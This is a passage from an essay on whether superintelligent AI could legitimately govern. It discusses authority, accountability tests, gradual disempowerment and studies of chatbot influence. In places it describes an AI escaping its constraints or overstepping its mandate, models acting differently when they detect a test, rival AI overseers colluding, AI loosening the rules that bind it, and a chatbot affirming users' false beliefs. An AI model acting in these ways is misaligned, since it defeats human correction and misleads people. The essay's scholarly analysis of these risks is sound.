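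This argument doesn't depend on any defect in the ruler, so it applies to a superintelligence as well. Computers can check a superintelligence's proofs, but they can't certify its views on abortion. Viehoff suggests one way of recognising better judgement. If I often disagree with someone at first but come round to her view after thinking it over, I have reason to trust her the next time I am in a hurry. A superintelligence might win almost everyone's trust this way. But a sufficiently persuasive machine could also do so without being right, and it is hard to say whether citizens could check its record by other means. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* notes that Raz restricts his account to cases in which people can still evaluate an authority's performance themselves.

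People might also obey the machine out of habit, without knowing why it deserved obedience. Children benefit from their parents' judgement in this way. But outsiders can limit or end parental authority, and Viehoff doubts that anyone in politics could do the same to a ruler. If a later version of the machine became less reliable, people who obeyed it out of habit would be slow to notice.

People can still give jobs to experts. Viehoff separates the claim that we must obey someone because she is an expert from the claim that an expert should fill an office that already has authority for other reasons. A machine might hold such an office, for example by running a central bank, but its authority would then come from the people who appointed it, which raises the separate question of consent.

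### When it is better to decide for oneself

Raz also sets an independence condition, under which a person can be subject to authority only in matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Viehoff mentions romantic choices as a case where deciding for oneself is more important. Even a flawless matchmaker could only advise a woman to marry, not give her a duty to do so. The condition protects people however wise the machine becomes, because it doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes. It probably also protects choices about religion, friendship and career, though Raz's formula doesn't specify exactly where to draw the line.

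It is less clear whether a whole people should decide some matters for itself, even if it decides badly. Donahue thinks that any form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from its individual members, too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Britons campaigned against slavery for decades before Parliament abolished it in most of the empire in 1833. If a machine had ordered abolition in 1780, the British would have had the right law without having had to change their minds.

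But the enslaved would have been free half a century earlier, and it would be monstrous to keep them waiting so that other people could achieve something. Estlund is also sceptical about treating a people as a single moral agent with its own right to govern itself. He adds that even if such an agent existed, its freedom wouldn't make its members self-governing. The case for collective independence seems strongest when the people who decide will also suffer the consequences of a mistake. A town that chooses an ugly design for its own square has wronged nobody, and the fact that the residents chose it counts somewhat in its favour.

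### Lazar on automatic authorities

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that making good decisions could not be enough to give a machine the right to rule. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title phrase for automated systems through which somebody exercises power over people by shaping what they can know, have and do, such as search engines and the programs that help courts decide whom to release on bail. The people who deploy such a system hold the power as long as they can control it effectively, but Lazar thinks the system itself probably holds it if it learns for itself and escapes their control.

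Lazar judges power by three standards, which he calls "what", "how" and "who". Power should serve good ends, follow proper procedures and be held by those with the authority to use it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google decided how contact-tracing apps on their phones would balance privacy against public health. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made that decision.

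Work on making AI safe and beneficial mostly concerns the "what". Lazar says proper procedure includes treating like cases alike, giving reasons that people can understand, and letting them challenge decisions and remove rulers who persistently misbehave. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) questions whether such standards apply as strongly to algorithms. It argues that secrecy makes human government illegitimate by violating duties to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to be bound by those duties. Even if they aren't, the people who install them are still responsible to the public.

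Lazar thinks it extremely unlikely that a machine could meet the "who" standard, because a people that handed over its government to one would no longer be determining its own affairs. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the related worry that citizens would come to defer blindly. They normally authorise their rulers on conditions, but nobody would seem qualified to resist a judgement that everyone regarded as superintelligent.

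Lazar concludes that researchers should try to prevent anyone from deploying all-powerful AI systems, rather than try to make such systems reliably serve human interests. Deployment should wait at least until somebody has solved the problems of legitimacy and authority, which may be impossible. Lazar compares inviting such a system to govern with handing power to "a benevolent but capricious human dictator".

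The word "capricious" makes this comparison easier to accept than it should be. Lazar has in mind systems like today's, whose behaviour even their makers can't fully predict. A perfectly dependable machine would not be capricious, but his objection about who should govern would still apply to it. Lazar also allows, however, that the good that power does might override such objections, even if they remain unanswered. If a machine could prevent a famine that no parliament knew how to prevent, it might be right to let it act, but that would not give it any authority over people after the famine had been averted.

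## Can people hold to account a system they cannot understand?

Suppose people gave a superintelligence a limited job, such as policing a fishing treaty, under a mandate that expired after five years unless parliaments renewed it. Its authority would come from the people who appointed it, which would avoid many of the objections to rule by experts. But when the mandate came up for renewal, the parliaments might be unable to tell whether it had done the job well.

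In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost argues that theories of government assume what he calls cognitive comparability, meaning that governors and governed have roughly equal mental powers. A minister may be cleverer than the journalists who question him, but not so much cleverer that they can never catch him out. Rost thinks nobody has examined this assumption because it has always held.

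### Six tests

Rost proposes six tests for any plan to give an AI system a part in government:

1. Legitimacy. The system needs a defensible claim to make decisions, beyond the fact that it makes them well.
2. Accountability. People must be able to see what it does, make it justify itself and impose penalties.
3. Corrigibility. Human institutions must be able to correct it or shut it down, using only the abilities they have.
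4. Non-domination. People in its power must be able to contest its decisions effectively, as Pettit requires.
5. Subsidiarity. It should handle only problems that lower levels of government can't, and something must keep it within those limits.
6. Resilience. If it breaks down, the rest of government must carry on.

A plan that fails any of these tests is inadequate. The standard is strict, and Rost admits that existing institutions don't meet it perfectly. He based the tests largely on what people already expect of unelected bodies such as central banks, and added corrigibility from AI safety research.

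### Checks that work

Central banks show how people can hold experts to account. Governments let these banks set interest rates because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. Few voters could follow a central bank's economic models, but the bank publishes its minutes, its governor has to answer legislators' questions, and politicians choose the next governor. With help from their own economists, legislators can see whether inflation is on target and whether the governor's excuses make sense. Each check can also make up for weakness in another. If the minutes are uninformative, legislators can question the governor, and if the governor is evasive, politicians can appoint somebody else.

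Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending by comparing defendants with people who have similar histories, rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis objected that the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. He could check the 21 answers about his record, including his 12 arrests, but not how the program weighed them.

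The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence but restricted the use of risk scores like those from COMPAS. A judge may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that some studies suggest bias against minorities. Justice Shirley Abrahamson added that the court hadn't understood COMPAS and that lawyers for both sides could say little about how it worked. She wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get," but her colleagues had refused the company's offer to file a brief.

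The court could insist on independent reasons because sentencing Loomis was well within a human judge's abilities. Rost doubts that people could keep a much more capable machine in the role of adviser. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. If officials overruled a superintelligence that often, and it got only 1% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, at least nine in ten of their overrides would be mistakes, and they would probably learn to stop overruling it.

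Rost's example of corrigibility is the Roman dictatorship. The Romans gave one man sweeping powers to deal with a particular emergency, on the understanding that he would then step down. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, is said to have ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. A dictator might have been able to resist removal, but he lived among people who expected him to go and could punish him if he didn't.

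Rost describes a strict limit of six months, which some historians doubt, but later events support his main point. The office fell out of use for more than a century, and by the time Sulla and Caesar revived it, the old expectations no longer restrained the men who held it. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and only his assassination removed him.

### A superintelligence with a limited mandate

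Rost then applies the tests to a superintelligence whose constitution confines it to a task such as checking compliance with treaties. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve it, and must periodically renew its mandate. He assumes it at least tries to do its job. Even so, he concludes it would fail four of the six tests, no matter how people built it.

The system would fail on legitimacy because citizens couldn't assess its reasons, and on non-domination because it could escape their control if it chose. It would fail on subsidiarity because its limits would weaken over time. Legislatures would keep giving it more work, since there would always be another problem it could handle better than they could. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards. The boundaries of its mandate would also be vague, since a ruling about fish can easily become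 a ruling about trade. It would fail on resilience because a fault in a single system could spread to everything that relied on it.

Rost thinks better design could repair the last two failures, with independent reviewers enforcing the limits of the mandate and several systems sharing the work. Enforcing the limits may be harder than it sounds. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected that a proposed regulation on collective action was not the Union's business. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among member governments, not because the parliaments were right. Reviewers of a superintelligence would also have to enforce its limits when it could truthfully show that exceeding them would save lives.

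He thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory, while accountability and corrigibility depend mainly on technical progress. A machine might accept correction because it wanted to, because its construction left it no choice, or because it was too weak to resist. A superintelligence is by definition not too weak, and nobody has shown how to build one that can't escape its constraints. A benevolent machine might well want to accept correction, perhaps because it saw that people's trust depended on its doing so, but its overseers would still have to know when it needed correcting.

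Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on this ability to judge the machine independently, so Rost expects them to fail together. Suppose three checks each miss an abuse of power one time in five. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If all three fail whenever the same overseers misjudge the machine, the abuse will get through one time in five.

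The argument has a weakness. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail by definition when the gap is radical. He needs to show that a superintelligence would create such a gap.

He also considers the objection that a machine that outclasses everyone was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. He replies that the tests can't have been rigged, because existing institutions get different results on them. But tests can distinguish among existing institutions and still be unfair to a machine, just as an exam in French can sort French pupils very well and still fail everyone who speaks only Japanese. His better reply is that the failures reveal unstated assumptions in democratic theories.

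### Opaque or incomprehensible?

Reasoning is opaque if people can't see it, and incomprehensible if they couldn't follow it even if they saw it, as a dog can't follow a chess game it is watching. COMPAS was a fairly simple statistical model, but it was opaque because the company behind it kept its workings secret. Today's large AI systems are opaque for technical reasons. Better tools may help with that, but no tool would help with incomprehensible reasoning.

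Rost thinks incomprehensibility is the only lasting obstacle to what Rawls called public reason. Rawls held that people who exercise political power must be able to justify it by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, and citizens can't knowingly accept a reason they can't follow. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defends a similar "publicity requirement". Under this requirement, reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority, so the powerful have to explain their decisions. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought laws should come out of discussion among free and equal citizens, which even a perfect explanation wouldn't provide.

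A machine could outdo people through speed, memory and patience while taking only steps that a person could understand. This casts doubt on Rost's prediction that a superintelligence will be incomprehensible, which assumes that it would lose its advantage if it kept to reasoning that humans could follow. In the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026, each of the roughly 17 million lines has to obey fixed rules. Reading them at ten seconds each would take more than five years without sleep, so most people could not get through the proof even if they could follow every line.

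Public reason also concerns how people justify a decision, not how they thought of it. If a machine worked out, by a process alien to us, that moving a flood barrier upstream would protect 2,000 more homes, engineers could still test the claim and residents could argue about the cost. But a clever enough machine could find a respectable argument for almost anything, so people would need to know that the reasons it gave were the ones it had acted on. That is a problem of opacity, and it may have a technical solution. A decision would be truly incomprehensible if it had no honest short explanation, because the best policy depended on a million small considerations and none of them was decisive.

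### Authorising a decision

Understanding matters for more than catching mistakes. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines a computer that drafts laws using vast amounts of data about what the public wants. Most people agree that its laws are far better than the politicians' own, and eventually it legislates alone. The public gets the laws it would have chosen if fully informed, but Slater thinks it still loses something because it no longer authorises them. Similarly, if an assistant orders new furniture without permission, his employer can reasonably object, even if she would have chosen the same furniture.

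Slater argues that a people directs its own life only if it is responsible for its important decisions, and that it can't be responsible for decisions it knows nothing about. The public would therefore need a regular say, and access to the reasons for preferring Landru's policies to the alternatives. Not everyone has to understand those reasons, since the people who do can explain them to the rest. But that wouldn't work if no human could understand them.

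How much people need to know is less clear. A patient can authorise a heart operation if she knows its purpose, risks and alternatives, without knowing how the heart-lung machine works. Voters could similarly authorise a machine's plan for the electricity grid if they knew what it would cost, who would lose from it and what the alternatives were. Like the patient, they would have to take the estimates on trust, though she can ask another surgeon for a second opinion.

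### Trusting what we cannot follow

People live quite happily under the power of experts whose reasoning they can't follow, but other experts can follow it. Hardly any airline passengers could explain how engineers know that the wings will stay on. They can rely on regulators to inspect the design, rivals to look for flaws, and investigators to examine the wreckage after a crash. These people know as much about wings as the engineers do. Nobody would know enough to check a superintelligence's reasoning in the same way, so the example doesn't refute Rost.

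Computer-checked proofs are a more promising model. The two organisations that certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis could rely on software that tests each step against fixed rules, without having to understand the proof as a whole. The core of such software can be simple enough for people to inspect.

This works because a result is often easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some time, but confirming that 83 times 97 does takes only a moment. An official could confirm that a machine's railway timetable never put two trains on the same stretch of track at once, even if she could never have devised the timetable herself. She would find it much harder to confirm that no better timetable existed. And she could not determine by calculation whether saving four minutes on the express was worth closing a village station.

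Many political decisions are even harder to check. The effects of a pension reform may take thirty years to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Rost adds that a superintelligence might change so much that no fair comparison remained, and that it might influence the statistics people use to judge it. People might even need its help to decide whether those statistics measure what they care about.

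Rost's thesis therefore seems right about some tasks and too pessimistic about others. He himself suggests confining such a system to areas where people can judge the results. By that standard, it would be much easier to hold a superintelligence to account for designing vaccines, which doctors can test in trials, than for conducting foreign policy.

### Machines that check machines

People who can't check a superintelligence themselves might be able to use another one to check it. In a fraud trial, jurors who couldn't audit a bank themselves listen to two accountants, each with a motive to expose the other's errors. The jurors have to judge only the points in dispute, which is easier than judging the accounts. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that developers have for several years used AI systems to test the safety of other AI systems. Researchers call the wider effort to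 supervise very capable systems "scalable oversight".

The rivals have to be independent and about equally persuasive, however. Kolt expects that most AI agents will be built on a handful of underlying models. An agent that drafted a law and another that ruled on it might then share values and blind spots, and their agreement would be worth no more than a second opinion from the same doctor. Rival systems might also collude, or one might be so much more persuasive that people sided with it even when it was wrong.

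Rost analyses only a single system, but thinks that several systems with different objectives could make government more resilient and might reduce domination. The people living under them would be rather like a small country between two empires. Such a country may run its own affairs for generations because neither empire dares to seize it while the other would object, but it can do little to preserve the balance on which its freedom depends.

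### The law's hold

People normally control powerful organisations through the law, which relies heavily on penalties. Kolt considers what might count as a penalty for an AI agent, such as confiscating its assets, barring it from certain activities or destroying it. Developers may not want to make their systems vulnerable to such penalties, people may be unable to impose them on a system more capable than they are, and the system may not be deterred. Chesterman (2026) similarly observes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that licensing, liability and sanctions all depend on a state that can compel obedience.

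The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that many people obey the law because they accept it as a standard for their own conduct. A driver may stop at a red light at three in the morning with nobody about. Kolt thinks an AI agent with this attitude would be highly desirable, since it might respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. A benevolent superintelligence might well be like this. But today's systems often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so it would be hard to tell a law-abiding machine from one that was pretending to be. Conscientious citizens also sometimes break laws they consider unjust. The courts can deal with such citizens, but might be powerless against a superintelligence that did the same.

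A machine could do harm even if it obeyed every law. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, whom Kolt quotes, imagines giving an AI system all the world's financial information and laws, and telling it to make as much money as it legally can. He expects it to find loopholes that humans could not understand, so nobody would notice what it was doing. Kolt concedes that the law has long had to deal with superhuman powers such as companies and governments, with mixed results. But as Chesterman points out, a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to human beings.

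Machines have also begun to write rules. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it will do so nationally. Anthropic credits several Claude models with helping to write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. Kolt worries that AI agents could loosen the rules that bind them, such as those on cryptocurrency trading.

AI systems might also produce rules that hardly deserve to be called law. The rules might change faster than people could learn them, or demand precautions no human could take, and judges' opinions might rest on reasoning nobody could follow. If rules adapted to circumstances from moment to moment, they would be neither general nor public, and Kolt says enforcing them would amount to arbitrary power. If machines enforced ordinary laws perfectly, they would also catch everyone who broke an unjust law in protest,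 which would remove one of the ways people get bad laws changed.

Some scholars would make AI systems legal persons, as companies are, so that the systems themselves could be liable for harm. Chesterman thinks states could do this but for now should not. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that an injured pedestrian should sue the car, which would own nothing to pay damages with. He also describes an alternative in which AI systems act only on behalf of people, so that a person or company is always liable. This is sensible for machines that people can supervise. With a superintelligence, it would be fairer to hold people liable for the decision to switch it on, which they could understand, than for each decision it made afterwards.

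## Could people lose self-government without ever deciding to give it up?

Many separate decisions to rely on AI could together leave people with very little influence over how they live, even if nobody ever decides to let a machine govern. For example, a company lets AI plan its deliveries, a ministry lets it draft replies to the public, and a widower who began by asking a chatbot what to cook ends up asking it how to vote. Each of these choices may be sensible on its own.

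*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people as a whole could lose control without a machine rebellion or a deliberate handover, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

### Being needed

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well. People partly steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, and these institutions can't run without people. A factory owner who despises his workers, for example, still has to pay them enough to turn up. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed protects people even more than elections do, though this is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people.

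States have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. Britain gave nearly all men the vote in 1918, after many men without a vote had served in the First World War. Governments that wanted skilled workers paid for schools, and according to Kulveit and colleagues, this schooling helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

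Markets depend on people as both workers and consumers. About 60% of the United States' national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so most of the economy consists of people producing things for other people. Cultures also need people to carry them on. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade its members to have sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have dwindled to a handful. If machines could spread a belief without people, it could survive however much it harmed its human followers.

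### From the payroll to the polling station

In a hypothetical country, the government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what wage-earners buy, and 20% from taxes on company profits. A haulage firm replaces its planners, and later its drivers, with AI. It can now charge less, so its rivals either adopt AI too or lose their customers. Some managers insist on checking the AI's decisions, but checking takes time, and the firms that check less win more business.

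As other industries follow, wages may rise at first, because people in the remaining jobs get more done with AI's help. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages then collapse before machines have taken over the last human tasks. Profits soar, and twenty years later the government gets £80 of every £100 of its revenue from companies that run on AI and £20 from everyone else.

Suppose the government is no poorer than before and pays every citizen an income that buys more than their old wages did. The citizens live better, but they have lost some of their power over the government. Ministers used to know that bad schools and untreated illness would eventually cost the treasury money. A general strike, which could once have stopped the country within days, would now go almost unnoticed. The government has also gained power over the citizens, because it can cut their payments.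 Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income from oil or other resources and so depend less on their people.

Citizens would also lose mass protest as a last resort. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces, who had prepared to stop them, let them pass. Human soldiers and police can refuse an order, and they may have relatives in the crowd. Automated forces would have no relatives and no scruples of their own, and AI surveillance might identify the organisers before anyone marched.

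People could lose self-government while still holding elections. If politicians increasingly asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant, voters' choice between parties would make less and less difference.

Persuasion's *AI Will Create Work, Not Decimate It* reports Geoffrey Hinton's similar worry that citizens with no economic role will become invisible to democratic institutions. But its author, an economist, doubts that people will lose that role. Entrepreneurs look for new ways to combine people with machines as well as cheaper ways to replace them, and the author thinks past progress owed far more to the combinations. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones, which AI might also take over. If machines surpassed people at every intellectual task,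 the historical record would be little reassurance, though people might still pay for a human barber or priest.

It is less certain that a government will neglect its citizens if its revenue comes from elsewhere. Norway has lived partly on oil since the 1970s and is still among the most democratic countries in the world. It was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Pensioners do little paid work in any country, yet politicians are afraid to offend them because they vote. But no democracy has ever been able to do without almost all of its citizens. Norwegians still run Norway's hospitals and police, and pensioners live among younger people who hope to draw a pension themselves.

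### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to protect citizens from the market, or public opinion to protect them from the state, can simply move the problem elsewhere. In the imagined country, the payments prevented poverty but made the citizens dependent on the government. If the state protected them from manipulative AI entertainment by deciding what they could watch, it would gain power over what they thought.

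Institutions also influence one another, whether or not people benefit. For decades, tobacco companies used their wealth to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and each success would give them more money for the next campaign.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume technology will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. This is questionable because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and courts that enforce contracts, which a society in serious decline might be unable to keep running. In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, however, institutions work better than ever but stop depending on people.

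Kulveit and colleagues call this milder version relative disempowerment. People might have plenty of money, little crime and excellent public services, but hardly any say. They compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. A benevolent superintelligence would presumably prevent the harsher version, but not necessarily the milder one, which could look very much like good care.

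### The shepherd and the flock

In the second volume of *Democracy in America*, published in 1840, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville worried that a government could weaken its people by taking good care of them. He admired the Americans' town meetings and voluntary associations, but he feared that people in democracies would withdraw into their families and private comforts and leave everything else to an immense protective power. It would keep them safe, foresee their needs and manage their most important affairs. It would be like a parent who tried to keep children from ever growing up instead of preparing them for adulthood. Tocqueville expected it to bend people's wills without breaking them, until the nation became a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as its shepherd.

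The people in Tocqueville's flock can still vote. They leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then take comfort in having chosen their own guardian. Tocqueville doubted that they would choose well, because people who had lost the habit of running their own affairs would be poor judges of who should run them.

Tocqueville's citizens lose their influence because they stop wanting it, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could stay as energetic and public-spirited as ever and still lose theirs because nobody needs them. A country could have both problems at once, and each would make the other harder to reverse.

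Tocqueville's prediction has not held up very well so far. Governments in western Europe now do most of what he feared, yet Danes, who have one of the most protective, vote in large numbers and join many clubs. Being looked after evidently doesn't make people passive by itself. But Danes are looking after one another. They pay for their welfare state, staff it and argue about it constantly, which gives them practice in running things. If a machine looked after them instead, they would get the benefits without that practice.

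Everyone is both a moral agent, who acts and answers for what she does, and a moral patient, who is affected by what others do. In *The rise of the robots and the crisis of moral patiency* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argued that robots and AI would make people less able and less willing to act as responsible agents, and so reduce them to patients. The machines wouldn't have to be malicious, or even especially intelligent, to do this. He thought this would threaten liberal democracy, which is based on the assumption that citizens can act for themselves.

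Suppose the parents in a village spend two years raising money for a playground, quarrelling over the slide and putting up the fence. Parents in the next village wake up to find that a machine has built them a better one. Their children have more fun, but the parents have done nothing and are no better prepared for the next problem, such as a dangerous road. In Danaher's view, these parents have become recipients of a good outcome.

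Not every gift of this kind is a loss. Most people are glad to be patients when they need a dentist, and parents who didn't have to build a playground could spend the time on something they cared about more. Danaher suggested in a later book, *Automation and Utopia*, that people could exercise their abilities in games and other pursuits they had chosen. That might preserve much of individual agency, but it would do little for self-government, because a people that put all its energy into games would still be leaving its laws to somebody else.

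### What people ask Claude to decide

Researchers can already study some of this, because millions of people consult AI about their lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, and two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

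They counted a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs were false, her value judgements weren't really her own, or her actions didn't fit her values. Suppose a woman wants to save a local forest from developers. An AI system could disempower her by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, by pressing her to value jobs over wildlife, or by writing a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

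A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe cases were rare. In the most common kind, Claude might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, for example by agreeing that the government was spying on him. This kind appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases.

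Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Some people asked Claude to write every word of their romantic messages, including the emojis, and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,000, someone seemed to have adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it. In about one in 5,600, someone had acted in a way that didn't seem to fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then complaining that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

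In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The kinds of people who left ratings may have changed during that time, so this isn't good evidence that AI was making people more dependent. People gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Those who showed signs of regretting their actions were less pleased, but people who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations above average. This supports part of Tocqueville's worry, since people may welcome the influence that misleads them.

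The study has other limits. It covers one company's chatbot and looks at conversations one at a time, so it can't track how people change over time. It has no comparison group, and some of the people who asked Claude whether to leave their husbands might otherwise have asked someone no better qualified. The AI classifier came within one severity level of human judges more than 95% of the time, but with only four levels, that is a loose standard.

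For self-government, the study's definition of disempowerment matters more than any of these problems. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as disempowering if it leaves people with true beliefs and actions that fit their values. That is reasonable for a study of chatbots. But under this definition, a superintelligence that told everyone the truth and arranged their lives as they would have wished would disempower no one, even if nobody could ever overrule it. People could therefore lose all political control while measured rates of disempowerment stayed low.

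### Losing the knack

Experiments give better evidence about cause and effect, though mostly about narrower skills. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse in an exam where nobody could use AI. Pupils who received hints did much better in practice than those without AI, and about as well in the exam.

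Adults can run into the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished only slightly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz about the tool, compared with 67% for the rest. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The sample was small, and the quiz came straight after the task, so the study can't show how either group would have done after months of practice.

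The people in both experiments were still learning. A study of experienced doctors (Budzyń et al., 2025) suggests that people might also lose skills they already have. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in only 22.4%. The result is worrying, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, because the doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI and other things, such as their workload, may have changed at the same time.

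None of this shows that a society is losing control of itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill isn't always disempowering, since hardly anyone is less free because they can't navigate by the stars. The skills that matter most for self-government are probably noticing that something is wrong, working out what one thinks about it and persuading other people. Solving equations may be related to these skills, but nobody has measured how closely. In the imagined country with the haulage firm, the citizens could lose their influence even if they kept all their skills.

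Evidence about whole societies would have to come from other measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of income that goes to workers, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. When they wrote, workers' share of income in the United States had stayed close to 60% for more than a century. Their forecast of what would happen if that changed has a plausible mechanism but little direct evidence so far.

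### Is AI a normal technology?

Some researchers think such forecasts misunderstand how technology changes societies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect it to transform economies, but over decades. A more capable model doesn't help a hospital until somebody turns it into a product, doctors learn to use it, and the hospital changes its procedures. The hospital may also have to persuade a regulator to change the rules.

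*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) mentions that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage between the laboratory and the hospital gives people a chance to decide what AI may do. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. A machine can be brilliant and still lack power if it has no bank account, no licence and no one's permission to act. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of human work.

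This is a strong reply to anyone who expects machines to take over soon after they become clever enough. It is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a process that needs no sudden jump and could take decades. The two sides disagree more about what people will do with their chances to intervene than about speed. Kulveit and colleagues think those who keep humans in charge will lose out to competitors. Air traffic control may have escaped this pressure because airlines can't switch to a cheaper control tower, but haulage firms and armies do have rivals.

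Human control can also become a formality in war. Boyd's 2026 essay *Offloading Ourselves* discusses Maven, an AI system that helps American forces choose targets. A person decides whether to fire each missile, but according to news reports Boyd cites, the operator has too little time to check the information behind the recommendation. Boyd concludes that the person in charge has in effect become a button-pusher. If many of the jobs controlling AI turned out like this, people would officially be in charge of AI without actually controlling it.

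Narayanan and Kapoor's view has shifted a little. In 2025 they thought their framework would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in July, Narayanan (2026) said it holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, and gave self-improving AI as an example. He still thought no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kapoor had also said from the start that they couldn't see beyond the fairly advanced AI they described, and that superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is incoherent. Their argument is therefore a good reason to expect time to adapt, but it doesn't cover what would happen if machines did surpass people at everything.

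In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (October 2026), Unger and Narayanan argue that AI could develop in ways that make workers more capable instead of replacing them, but that too much research aims at replacement. They blame the culture of computer science and, in part, economic incentives. They see some of the same pressures as Kulveit and colleagues but are more hopeful that people can change course.

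### Power for the people with chatbots

AI may also give people influence they never had. The handbook introduction *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that could help citizens follow a long public debate, check claims and see where they agree. Sharoff, a contributor to the handbook, observes that public debate favours people who already know the right vocabulary. AI could explain official documents in ordinary language and help people turn their own experience into arguments that officials will recognise, though it might also introduce errors or bias.

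This could strengthen self-government. A cleaner who has never written to the council could object to the closure of her bus route as fluently as a barrister. She would still be speaking for herself, provided the letter expressed what she thought. She might also learn something about how the council works.

AI can help a cleaner write a well-argued letter to her council that she couldn't have written before, but the influence she gains is harder to keep once everyone has the same help. If 20,000 residents send such letters, no official can read them all, so the council will use AI to summarise them and perhaps to draft the replies. The cleaner's influence then depends on what the summary includes. She is better off than before only if somebody at the council still has a reason to care what she thinks.

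## Why do some conservatives resist contact with superhuman machines?

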